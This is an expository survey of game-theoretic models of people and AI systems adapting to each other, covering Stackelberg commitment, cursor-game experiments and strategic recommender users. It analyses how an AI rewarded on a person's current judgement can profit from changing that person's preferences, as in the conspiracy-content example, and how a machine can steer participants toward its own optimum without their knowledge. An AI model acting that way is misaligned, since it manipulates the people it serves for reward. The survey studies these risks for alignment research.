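# Game-theoretic models of humans and AI systems adapting to each other

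## A person as part of the environment, and a person as a player

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Economists used it early on to study firms and bidders, and computer scientists now use it to study people and AI systems that adjust to each other. For example, a video site's recommender system learns from what its users watch, and some users know this and choose what to watch accordingly. Chatbot users work out which phrasings get results, while the developer trains the next version on their ratings.

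This adjustment is relevant to the AI safety question of how AI systems affect what people want. Preference influence occurs when an AI's actions change what a person wants or how they evaluate outcomes. A change in beliefs or behaviour alone does not count. Someone who learns that a restaurant has closed and eats elsewhere has changed their beliefs and behaviour, but still likes the same food. Most formal work on preference influence treats the person as part of the AI's environment, whose state the AI's actions can change. A smaller body of work treats the person as a second player, who chooses actions and has expectations about the AI.

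### The person as a state

The usual model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function scores every step. For a delivery robot the state might be its position and battery charge, and the reward might be a point for each parcel delivered. The agent acts on a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps $H$, the horizon:

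$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $R$ is the reward function, which is fixed. A fixed reward function is reasonable for parcels, but less so when the reward stands for a person's judgement, because people change their minds, sometimes under the influence of the system they are judging.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the model to cover this. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Given $s_t$, $\theta_t$ and the AI's action, the transition rule gives the probabilities of both the next state of the world, $s_{t+1}$, and the person's next cognitive state, $\theta_{t+1}$. The same event can therefore have different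 rewards, depending on which cognitive state's reward function is used to evaluate it.

Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system either does nothing or shows him conspiracy content. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one step without exposure turns him back. His evaluations are as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
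| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which scores each step according to Bob's state at that step. Doing nothing throughout earns $10H$. Showing the content throughout scores $-100$ at the first step, when Bob still hates it, and 100 at every later step, for a total of $100H - 200$. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing the content earns 0, but over three steps the totals are 30 and 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the optimal policy is to influence Bob and keep influencing him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's state at the time of clicking.

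The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of it for deterministic models in which the person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the original one after the change. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, influence is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough.

The AI could instead score everything by Bob's initial evaluation. This protects him if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it leads the AI to keep him one. Scoring by his final evaluation is worse, because the AI then gains from influencing him even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. The scores alone are not enough to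 choose between them. In the paper's second example, Diana is too tired to exercise and resents an AI trainer's nudges until she has had one, after which she welcomes them. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge.

$\theta$ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current techniques for learning a reward function from human feedback cannot separate them. This complicates the use of $\theta$ to study preference influence. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice. The model may therefore represent Bob the same way whether he enjoys conspiracy content only because the AI has misinformed him or because his values have changed.

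### What Bob cannot do

Bob takes no actions in the model, where he consists of four scores and a rule for moving between two states. He cannot foresee that a video will change him and close the page to avoid it, resist the video once he sees it, or delete his account. He also cannot click on things he dislikes to mislead the system about his tastes, or learn how the system picks its content.

The transition rule in a single-agent model can account for some of this. If users like Bob leave 30 per cent of the time after a conspiracy video, the modeller can write that into the rule. If Bob grows suspicious after three such videos, the modeller can include his viewing history in the state. This works for a *learning human*, a person whose behaviour changes with experience according to some rule. It does not work for a *strategic human*, who chooses actions while anticipating how the AI will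 respond. Such a person reacts to the AI's policy, including what the AI would do in situations that have not come up. The transition rule depends only on the current state and action, so it stays the same when the AI's policy changes, even though a strategic Bob would change his behaviour. To capture that change, the modeller can give Bob actions of his own, which makes the problem a game.

### Actions, payoffs and best responses

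A game specifies the players, the actions each player can take, the payoff to each player for every combination of actions, and what each player knows when choosing. Payoffs measure how much a player favours an outcome and need not be money.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) includes a small table of payoffs. Conitzer doesn't say what the rows and columns represent, but the numbers fit a shopping assistant that can recommend either a sponsored product or the one that suits the customer, and a customer who can follow or ignore the recommendation. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the customer's second.

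| | Customer ignores | Customer follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends the sponsored product | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| AI recommends the suitable product | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A player's *best response* is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the AI recommends the sponsored product, the customer's best response is to ignore the recommendation, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If the AI recommends a suitable product, the customer's best response is to follow the recommendation. The AI's best response is to recommend the sponsored product whether the customer ignores or follows the recommendation, since 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2.

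A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing theirs alone. In this game's only equilibrium, the AI recommends the sponsored product, the customer ignores the recommendation, and each gets 1. If the AI recommended the suitable product and the customer followed the recommendation, the AI would get 2 and the customer would be no worse off. But that outcome is unstable because the AI could then switch to the sponsored product and get 3, and the customer can work this out in advance.

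Some games have no equilibrium, and Carroll and colleagues describe one in an appendix. They consider a critic who argues that if natural Bob truly objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty should grow with the horizon until influence scores lower than doing nothing. Over ten steps, a penalty of 801 would be enough, since influence would then score 99 and doing nothing would score 100. But influenced Bob can respond by raising his own score for the content from 100 to 101, which lifts the total for influence to 108. Natural Bob then raises his penalty again, and the cycle continues because nothing caps the numbers that either may report. The players are two versions of one man, each best-responding to the other, and the AI only adds up their scores.

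### Commitment

The shopping assistant does poorly in equilibrium because the customer cannot count on it. *Commitment* means binding oneself to a policy that the other player knows and can rely on. According to Conitzer, the committing player must be unable to backtrack, and the other player must see the commitment before moving. If the AI commits to the suitable product, the customer follows, and the payoffs rise from 1, 1 to 2, 1. The customer would disregard a mere announcement, because the AI would still gain 1 by breaking its word whatever the customer did.

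A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, best-responds. The leader may commit to a mixture of actions with fixed probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI recommends the suitable product. The customer expects $p$ from following the recommendation and $1-p$ from ignoring it, and so follows whenever $p$ is above one half. If the customer follows, the AI expects $2p + 3(1-p) = 3 - p$, which grows as $p$ falls, so the AI does best by being just reliable enough that the customer still follows. At $p = 0.51$ it gets 2.49. At exactly one half the customer is indifferent, so the definition needs a rule for ties. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (2019) uses the common rule that an indifferent follower picks the response that is better for the leader. The AI then gets 2.5, its *Stackelberg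 value*, which is the most it can secure by committing to one fixed, possibly randomised, action against a best-responding follower.

All this depends on the customer knowing the odds but not which kind of recommendation she has received. If she could tell the two kinds apart, she would ignore the sponsored ones, and randomising could never earn the AI more than 2.

The customer gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium and 1 when the AI commits to the suitable product, but only 0.5 when it commits to the even mixture. An AI's power to commit can thus leave a perfectly rational person worse off, even if nobody has deceived her about the policy. The leader, here the AI, never loses from the power to commit optimally, provided that ties are broken in its favor. As Conitzer explains, it could always commit to its own part of a Nash equilibrium and do at least as well as before.

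The outcome also depends on who leads. If the customer commits first, the AI answers with the sponsored product whatever she has chosen, so she commits to ignoring it and both get a payoff of 1 again. Either the person or the AI system could be the leader. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI assistant, unlike a person struggling with self-control, can credibly commit to a plan, assuming the person cannot switch it off. But many users can switch it off, and a company that retrains its system every few weeks does not hold it to a fixed policy. Whether a deployed system counts as a committed leader therefore has to be checked case by case.

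The leader must know the follower's payoffs to find its best commitment, so the follower can also gain by acting as if its payoffs were different. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) studies this strategy. Suppose the customer behaves as though ignoring a suitable recommendation were worth 0.9 to her, when it is really worth 0. She then appears willing to follow recommendations only if $p$ is at least 10/11. An AI that treats these apparent payoffs as real commits to recommending the suitable product about 91 per cent of the time. Its payoff drops from 2.5 to about 2.09, while her true payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. Bob cannot do this because the AI already knows his scores.

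### Four things that may adapt

When a modeller writes that a person "adapts" to an AI, at least four things could be changing. In the shopping example, the customer's *actions* change if she stops following recommendations. Her *beliefs* change if she used to think 30 per cent of them were sponsored and now thinks 70 per cent are. Or she may have no opinion about the assistant and just keep a rough running average of how well following its recommendations has turned out. That average is the *current state of her learning rule*, and she can act on it without any theory of why the assistant behaves as it does. Her *preferences* change if she comes to like the sponsored product itself.

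A customer may start following sponsored recommendations because she is mistaken about the odds, because she has had a run of good luck, or because her tastes have changed. Only the change in taste is preference influence, and a log of her purchases will not always show which reason applies.

A change of preference also affects the game differently from the other changes. If the customer's payoff from following a sponsored recommendation rises from 0 to 2, following becomes her best response to anything the AI does. In the only Nash equilibrium, the AI recommends the sponsored product and the customer buys it. The AI gets 3, more than any commitment could earn it under the old payoffs. The customer gets 2 under her new preferences, but 0 under her old ones. Best response and both kinds of equilibrium take the payoffs as given, so they can't settle which figure to use, and Bob's problem remains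 even when the person is modeled as a player.

Most games in the literature let actions, beliefs and learning states change while preferences stay fixed. For example, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate matrix games between AI agents that maximise expected payoff and artificial "humans" whose preferences follow prospect theory, a psychological model in which losses weigh more than equal gains. Some of these humans know the whole game and others learn as they play, but the way they value outcomes is fixed in advance. In the static model of *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people act through AI agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each person has one of two preference types, one of which gains extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation, and the AI turns those preferences into behaviour without altering them.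 *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) calls for game theory to account for differences in cognitive make-up and resources between people and AI agents. That would make the players' reasoning more realistic, but it would not explain where their preferences come from. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses preferences that change during a game as something still to be modelled, but these are the preferences of AI agents. An agent might adopt a new goal because its future self, pursuing that goal, would serve the present one better.

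The habit of holding tastes fixed predates AI. Carroll and colleagues trace it in part to the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who argued in 1977 that appeals to changing tastes tend to be ad hoc explanations that cover for a failure of analysis. Their argument has some force, because a modeller who can change a person's wants at will can explain any behaviour. But it is a weaker reason to leave out preference change when one of the players can benefit from causing it.

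## A laboratory game in which a person and a machine adapt to each other

The shopping assistant and its customer are hypothetical, and each has only two actions. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tests a richer game on real people. The data were collected in 2020, and a version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. The numbers below come from the 2023 preprint.

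A participant moves a cursor left or right across a browser window to keep a black bar as small as possible. The cursor's position is a number $h$, which runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The height of the bar also depends on a second number, $m$, which a computer program sets and the participant never sees. The person's cost, which the bar displays, and the machine's cost are:

$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

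$$c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, so each player does better as its cost falls. The person's cost is zero at $h = 0.1$, $m = 0.7$, and the machine's is zero when $h$ and $m are both zero. Neither player can bring its own cost to zero alone, because each controls only one of the two numbers. Chasnov and colleagues chose the coefficients to place the game's standard solutions well apart, so they could tell from the recorded actions which solution people had reached.

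### Where play could settle

If the machine holds $m$ fixed, the person's cost changes with $h$ at the rate $h - m/3 + 2/15$. Setting this to zero gives the person's best response, $h = m/3 - 2/15$. The machine's cost changes with $m$ at the rate $m - h$, so its best response is to copy the cursor, $m = h$. Both conditions hold only at $h = m = -0.2$, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose the machine copies the cursor instantly. Moving the cursor then changes both numbers at once, and the person's cost becomes

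$$c_H(h,h) = \tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

which is lowest at $h = 0.2$. The point (0.2, 0.2) is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium: the person moves, and the machine best-responds.

The machine could lead instead. If it committed to a single value of $m$, as the leader in the shopping game committed to a single mixture, its best choice would be $m = -0.08$. The person would respond with $h = -0.16$, and the machine's cost would be 0.016, only a little below its cost of 0.020 at the Nash equilibrium. The machine can do far better by committing to a rule that makes $m$ depend on $h$. In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a response for every action the follower might take, and the follower then chooses its best action under that rule.

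Take rules of the form $m = Lh$, where the machine chooses the slope $L$. The person's cost is then

$$c_H(h,Lh) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{L}{3} + \tfrac{7L^2}{30}\right)h^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{15} - \tfrac{22L}{75}\right)h + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

The machine's cost is zero if the person chooses $h = 0$, since the rule then sets $m$ to zero as well. The person will choose $h = 0$ if the middle term vanishes, which happens at $L = 5/11$. Under this rule, moving the cursor right from zero increases the bar's height at a rate of 2/15 through $h$ itself and decreases it at a rate of $22/75 \times 5/11 = 2/15$ through the machine's reaction. The two effects cancel, leaving only the squared term, which grows in both directions, so $h = 0$ is the person's best choice. If the machine had instead held $m$ at 0, the person would have moved to −2/15.

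One more candidate depends on what each player expects of the other. A *conjecture* is a player's estimate of how the other's action will change if its own action changes. Players at a Nash equilibrium act as if the other's action would not change. At the human-led Stackelberg point, the person correctly expects the machine to follow one for one, but the machine still treats the cursor as unresponsive. In fact, if something pushes $m$ up by 0.1 there, the person's best reply is to move the cursor left by 0.02. A machine that measured this slope of −0.2 would change its rule from $m = h$ to $m = 1.17h$. The person would react to the new rule with a different slope, and the machine would revise its rule again. This process ends at a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, where each player's conjecture matches the other's actual policy, and each policy is best given the conjecture.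 In this game, the machine's slope rises to about 1.35 and play settles near (0.276, 0.373).

The costs in this table are arithmetic from the two formulas, not measurements.

| Outcome | $h$, $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.276, 0.373 | about 0.060 | about 0.043 |
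| Machine's optimum (machine-led reverse Stackelberg) | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1, 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

The machine more than doubles its cost by refining its conjecture. Each revision is its best reply to the person's current slope, but that slope changes as soon as the machine's rule does. The table also shows that whether the machine wins at the person's expense depends on the baseline. Steering to (0, 0) leaves the person worse off than leading would, but better off than at Nash.

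### The speed of the machine decides who leads

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments on this game, each with 20 new participants from the recruitment site Prolific. Participants received a flat two dollars for a session of 10 to 14 minutes.

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in whatever direction lowers the cost. For this cost function the update is

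$$m_{\text{new}} = m - \alpha(m - h)$$

so the adaptation rate $\alpha$ is the share of the gap between $m$ and the cursor that the machine closes at each step. It took 60 steps a second. At $\alpha = 0.003$ it needs almost four seconds to close half the gap, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ about a tenth of a second. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates from 0 to 1. The program reversed the direction of the cursor in some trials so that people couldn't memorise a good position.

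At the slowest rate, the cursor positions were statistically indistinguishable from Nash and clearly different from the human-led Stackelberg point. At the fastest rate the reverse was true, and in between, play shifted from one to the other. The results at the two extremes are weaker evidence than they seem, because in both cases the person only had to find the lowest point of a fixed curve. At $\alpha = 0$ the program held $m$ at its Nash value of −0.2, and at $\alpha = 1$ the machine copied the cursor exactly. The two players were really adjusting to each other only at the intermediate rates.

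The faster player follows because the slower one sees its reaction while still choosing. A person tests a cursor position by moving there and looking at the bar. With a slow machine, $m$ has hardly changed by the time they look, so they find the best reply to the current $m$. The machine then drifts towards the cursor, the person adjusts, and the pair reaches the Nash equilibrium. With a fast machine, the bar already reflects the machine's reaction, so the person chooses as a leader would.

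The person need not know that they are leading. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simulated human that tries two nearby positions, waits for the machine to react, and moves towards the one with the lower cost. It learns without knowing that there is another player. A simpler learner that followed the slope of its own cost while treating $m$ as fixed would not reproduce the pattern, because play would settle at the Nash equilibrium however fast the machine adapted.

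Physical games between people also suggest that reaching an equilibrium takes little deliberate strategy. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs play movement versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a rope-pulling game. The pairs mostly reached Nash equilibria, while individuals playing both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

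In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the speed test in games where one or both players control two numbers, with 30 people in each version. When both players controlled two numbers, the cursor settled near the Nash equilibrium at an AI learning rate of 0.001, around the middle of the screen at 0.01, and near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. The AI's cost was lowest at 0.01 because its optimum lay between the two equilibria. A developer could therefore steer the outcome of such a game by tuning only the learning rate, without a model of the person.

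They gave another 30 participants a small map of shaded dots around the cursor, with lighter dots for lower costs, instead of a circle that showed only the current cost. Play shifted towards Nash, and at the middle rate the person's cost went up. The likely reason is that the map shows what each nearby position would cost *if the AI stayed where it was*. That comparison defines a Nash equilibrium, but it is misleading when the AI reacts to the person's moves. Following the lighter dots could therefore raise people's costs even though the map was accurate at every instant.

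A difference in sampling rate complicates this comparison. The first display ran at 60 samples a second and the map at 24. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, it adapted more slowly in the map condition at the same $\alpha$, and slower adaptation would by itself move play towards the Nash equilibrium.

### Measuring the person's reaction, and steering it

The second experiment of Chasnov and colleagues had the machine carry out the conjectural process described above. It started from the rule $m = h$ and ran trials in pairs, adding a small constant to $m$ in the second trial of each pair. The change in the median cursor position, divided by the change in the median $m$, gave the machine's conjecture about the person, $\tilde{L}_H$. It then switched to the rule that is optimal under that conjecture, whose slope is

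$$L_M = \frac{1 - 2\tilde{L}_H}{1 - \tilde{L}_H}$$

and repeated this for ten rounds of two 20-second trials.

Play began at the human-led Stackelberg point, as predicted. By the last round, the slopes of both players' policies were statistically indistinguishable from the conjectural equilibrium and significantly different from where they had started. The actions had moved significantly away from (0.2, 0.2) but were still significantly short of (0.276, 0.373). The theory predicted people's reactions to a change in $m$ well, and the cursor's final position less well. The shift helped the person and hurt the machine, as the table would suggest.

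In the third experiment, the machine used policy gradient, a trial-and-error method, to search for a better rule. It again ran trials in pairs, but now the second trial used a slightly different slope. The machine compared its own cost in the two trials and moved the slope in the direction that lowered it. It never estimated the person's cost function. The machine started again from $m = h$, and over ten rounds play moved from the human-led Stackelberg point to close to (0, 0), the machine's optimum.

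Final actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg point. Their difference from the machine's optimum narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07 for the person and 0.06 for the machine). The machine's cost was not significantly above its minimum, but the slopes of both policies differed significantly from the predicted ones.

The narrow results deserve some caution. The paper lists 19 degrees of freedom for every test, which corresponds to 20 participants. But a t statistic is roughly the effect size times the square root of the number of observations, so the reported figures fit about 40 observations in the first experiment, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. With 10 observations, a test can easily miss a real gap between the machine's optimum and the place where people stopped.

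The evidence for the direction of the movement is stronger, because Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment in several forms. They started the machine from $m = 0$ instead of $m = h$, and they tested it with each of nine different optima. In both cases, play moved to the machine's optimum, and in the later rounds the range of the middle half of the recorded actions included that optimum. They also reran all three experiments with cost functions of a different mathematical form, again with 20 people each, and play shifted in the predicted directions.

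### Machines that use the same methods to help

The third machine improved its position by varying its rule and watching what the person did. A machine can use the same technique for the person's benefit. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave both players the same cost, $\frac{1}{2}h^2 + \frac{1}{2}m^2$, but gave only the person information about it. The machine had to find the point of lowest cost from the actions alone.

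In the simplest version, each round has two trials. In one, the machine holds $m$ at its current guess, and the position where the person settles becomes the machine's new guess for the best $h$. In the other, $m$ rises one for one with the cursor, so the person can shift $m$ by moving and will give up some accuracy in $h$ to bring $m$ closer to where they want it. The value of $m$ when they settle becomes the machine's next guess for $m$. If the person always best-responds, the guess for $h$ is right after one round, and from then on the error in $m$ halves every round.

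Eighty people played this version, ten from each of eight starting points, and another 60 played versions in which one or both players controlled two numbers. In every version, the machine's guesses converged on the true optimum and closely followed the simulations. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa (2026) presents this as an alignment problem, asking whether a helper can provably serve an objective it never observes.

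A participant would have trouble telling this helper from the machine in the third experiment. Both set $m$ by a rule, change the rule slightly between trials, and respond to what the person does. They differ in the formula they use to choose the next rule from the person's behavior, but the participant doesn't see that formula.

Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, bring the game closer to a practical use. Their 30 participants wore a robotic wrist exoskeleton and tracked a moving target on a screen. The model treats person and robot as players who each minimise a cost over a short stretch of time ahead. The person's cost combines tracking error and effort. The robot's cost includes its own error and effort and also the person's effort, and a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the balance:

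$$J_r(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \left[(1-\lambda)\,u_r^\top \bar{R}\,u_r + \lambda\, u_h^\top \bar{R}\,u_h + S\right]dt$$

Here $u_r$ and $u_h$ are the robot's and the person's commands, $\bar{R}$ is a fixed weighting of effort, and $S$ consists of tracking error and small terms that keep the calculation stable. The robot assists least at $\lambda = 0$ and most at $\lambda = 1$.

This controller depends on estimating the person's cost, which the cursor experiments avoided. It searches for the weights on error and effort that best explain what the person did over a recent window of movement, assuming that both sides were playing a Nash equilibrium. It then computes the robot's next command from the same game. Hafs and colleagues report that the interaction stayed stable and reduced the person's effort, that the robot detected individual patterns that were consistent over time, and that changing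 $\lambda$ changed how people behaved.

Suppose a wearer starts to push less. In a model that leaves out the robot's contribution, this might look like reduced interest in following the target. In the game model, it can also be the wearer's best response to a robot that does more of the work, with the wearer's weights unchanged. If the estimated weights themselves drifted, the cause could be fatigue as easily as a change in what the wearer cares about. The controller also has to know the target path in advance, which is reasonable in a rehabilitation exercise but harder to arrange when people choose their own goals.

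### Preferences fixed by instruction

Isa and colleagues say a key limitation of their study is that the experimenter prescribes the cost, which is also true of the other cursor games. Participants wanted a small bar because the instructions asked for one, and in the three original experiments their pay did not depend on its size. People with their own stakes, or with goals they could not read off a screen, might explore less patiently or settle for a good enough result. Chasnov and colleagues take the close fit with theory as a sign that the results may carry over to settings where people approximately optimise their own utility. The fit supports this only to the extent that feedback on people's real goals is as immediate and accurate as the bar.

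Hiding the machine's action also matters because it limits how strategically a participant could act. A person who understood the third experiment could have resisted by keeping the cursor at 0.2 whatever the slope. The machine's cost would then have been $0.04\left(\frac{1}{2}L^2 - L + 1\right)$, which is lowest at $L = 1$, so the machine would have stayed close to $m = h$. The person's cost would have stayed at about 0.080 instead of rising to 0.096. Holding still would have added almost nothing to the person's cost at the beginning, since 0.2 is already the best response to $m = h$. Participants instead adapted to each new slope, which was the right choice within each trial but also gave the machine the data it needed to keep lowering the slope.

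At least one participant may have noticed an opening of this kind. After the first experiment, the participant complained that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still". This is partly right when the machine is slow. Someone who leaves the cursor at 0.2 will see the bar shrink as $m$ gradually rises in response, and will end up with a lower cost than at the Nash equilibrium. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if people started to reason about the machine's policy, the machine could go one level higher, and so on without end. They saw no such regress, and suggest that limited computing resources on both sides may explain its absence.

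Like the shopping assistant's commitment, the rule $m = \frac{5}{11}h$ works even on someone who knows about it, because zero is still the person's best cursor position. So the rule does not manipulate people in the sense of exploiting bad reasoning or a false belief about the machine. The search that led to the rule is harder to classify, because the people it succeeded with did not know that their responses were training the machine, and it might have failed if they had known.

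The machine did not influence the person's preferences in any of these experiments. In the third, the cursor moved from 0.2 to 0 while $c_H$ stayed the same, which the experimenters know because they wrote $c_H$ themselves. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the formula for $c_H$, so a log of cursor positions would be as ambiguous as the shopping customer's log of purchases.

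## Recommender users who change their behaviour to train the algorithm

Unlike participants in the cursor experiments, who did not know that their movements were training a machine, people who use TikTok or Spotify usually know that the service learns from what they play, skip and like. Some change their behaviour to influence what it recommends. For example, a listener may avoid pressing "like" on a song she enjoys because she doesn't want a week of similar songs. Researchers call this *strategization*. It conflicts with the assumption behind most recommender systems that a person's response to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that recommended it.

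### Why ignore a film you like?

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe a repeated game between one user and one platform. At each step the platform recommends an item $Z$, the user responds with a behaviour $B$, such as a click, and the two receive payoffs $U(Z,B)$ and $V(Z,B)$. The platform has a list of user models, each of which predicts how one kind of user would respond to each item. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each response. An algorithm $p$ then uses these probabilities to choose the next recommendation. The platform is the Stackelberg leader because it commits to the algorithm and the list of models before play starts, and the user knows both.

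A *naive* user does whatever pays best at that moment:

$$B \in \arg\max_{B'} U(Z,B')$$

Her behaviour is the same under every algorithm. A *strategic* user chooses a policy $q$ for its effect on what the platform will conclude about her:

$$q^* \in \arg\max_{q}\ \min_{\mu}\ \overline{U}\big(p(\cdot\,;\mu),\,q\big)$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over the sets of probabilities the platform could settle on in the long run if she keeps to $q$. $\overline{U}$ is her average payoff per recommendation, minus a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour. The minimum means she prepares for the worst of these outcomes. Because only the long run counts, the platform can't remove her incentive to change her behaviour by waiting a month before it uses new data.

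Cen and colleagues' main example is a film service that sorts its catalogue into horror and comedy. It has three user models, for people who like only horror, only comedy, or everything. They state the example in general terms, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there are ten films of each kind, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. Clicking on a film is worth 1 to her if she likes it and -1 if she dislikes it, and ignoring a film is worth 0. The platform earns 1 from every click. Each model predicts that a user clicks 80 per cent of the time on the kinds of film she likes, and never on anything else.

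If she is naive, she clicks on all ten films she likes. Her first click on a comedy permanently rules out the horror-only model, which gave that click a probability of zero, and her first click on a horror film rules out the comedy-only model. The only remaining model is of someone who likes everything, so the platform recommends all twenty films equally often, and she clicks on half of what she sees.

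If she is strategic, she ignores the two comedies. A user ignores a comedy with probability 1 under the horror-only model and 0.2 under the model of someone who likes everything, so four ignored comedies cut the odds of the second model by a factor of 625. The platform adopts the horror-only model and fills 99 per cent of her feed with horror, keeping the rest for random exploration. She now clicks on about 79 per cent of recommendations. Her payoff and the platform's both rise from 0.5 to 0.79 per recommendation.

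The platform gains because none of its available descriptions fit a horror fan who likes two comedies, and she picked the one that worked best for her. Cen and colleagues prove that users' strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff in this example if the algorithm stays the same. In the general game, such behaviour can raise the platform's payoff when the two sides' interests are close enough.

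### Data that are accurate for only one algorithm

The platform's data on the user are now consistent with her never clicking on comedies. The horror-only model appears to fit very well, because it predicts that she will click on 79 per cent of recommendations and she does. The fit breaks down when the platform changes its algorithm.

Suppose the platform adds a toxicity filter that cuts the weight of flagged films to a hundredth. The filter flags nine horror films, including all eight that she likes, and the eight comedies that she dislikes. Using the horror-only model, the platform forecasts that her click rate will fall from 0.792 to 0.785. But the filter reverses her best policy, which is now to ignore horror and click on the two comedies she likes. The platform then settles on the comedy-only model, and her click rate rises to about 0.96. A platform that trusted its forecast would reject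 the filter, even though it benefits both sides.

Cen and colleagues show that if users are naive and the platform's list of models is fine-grained enough, the platform can forecast its payoff under any well-behaved new algorithm to any desired precision. If users are strategic, however, then for any algorithm there is another one arbitrarily close to it, and some set of user tastes, for which the forecast can miss by nearly the widest possible margin. This can happen even if the platform's models can describe every possible behaviour almost exactly. This worst-case result assumes that the platform's payoffs vary about as much whatever the user does, and it doesn't establish how often an ordinary update would mislead a platform. The forecast fails because a slight change in the algorithm can make a different pretence the best one, so the user's behaviour changes abruptly. A developer who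 saw the horror fan switch to comedy after the filter arrived might mistake this for preference influence, although the fan still likes the same ten films.

Better user models do not necessarily help. Suppose the platform adds a model that fits her pretended behaviour more closely than the horror-only model does, but gives her a feed she likes less. To avoid that feed, she has to move further from her natural behaviour, and both she and the platform can end up worse off. Tracking a less deliberate signal, such as how long people pause on a post, works only until users find out and start to manage their pauses too.

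Cen and colleagues propose removing users' motive to strategize. They call a platform *κ-trustworthy* if users gain nothing by strategizing and a naive user's long-run payoff is at least $\kappa$. The second condition is needed because users would also gain nothing by strategizing on a platform that showed only videos everyone hated. They recommend offering users several feeds to choose from and better ways to give feedback.

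### Appearing more typical than you are

When a platform has many users, each user's incentive to strategize also depends on what other people like. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a platform that commits to a recommendation policy, shows new users a varied sample of content during a "cold start", and uses their behaviour in that period to choose what to show them later. In the model, the users and the platform want the same thing, so any harm comes from users' signalling during the cold start rather than from a conflict of interest.

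The example has a majority group and a minority group. Each has its own kind of content, which the other group dislikes, and both enjoy most mainstream content. The period after the cold start counts twice as much as the cold start itself. The platform assumes that each user's record reflects their true preferences. After the cold start, it serves minority content to users who have consumed any of it or whose record is empty, and majority content to users who have consumed only mainstream or majority content.

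Watching a mainstream video is risky for a minority user because, if her record happens to contain no minority content, a single mainstream view is enough for the platform to classify her as a majority user. Her best response is to skip mainstream content entirely, although she would enjoy most of it. Majority users give up nothing, since behaving naturally already gets them the right recommendations.

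Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users would watch their own group's content even when they don't like the particular item. The example supports this conclusion less well. A minority user who avoids mainstream content gets minority recommendations whatever else she does, so the extra viewing gains her nothing.

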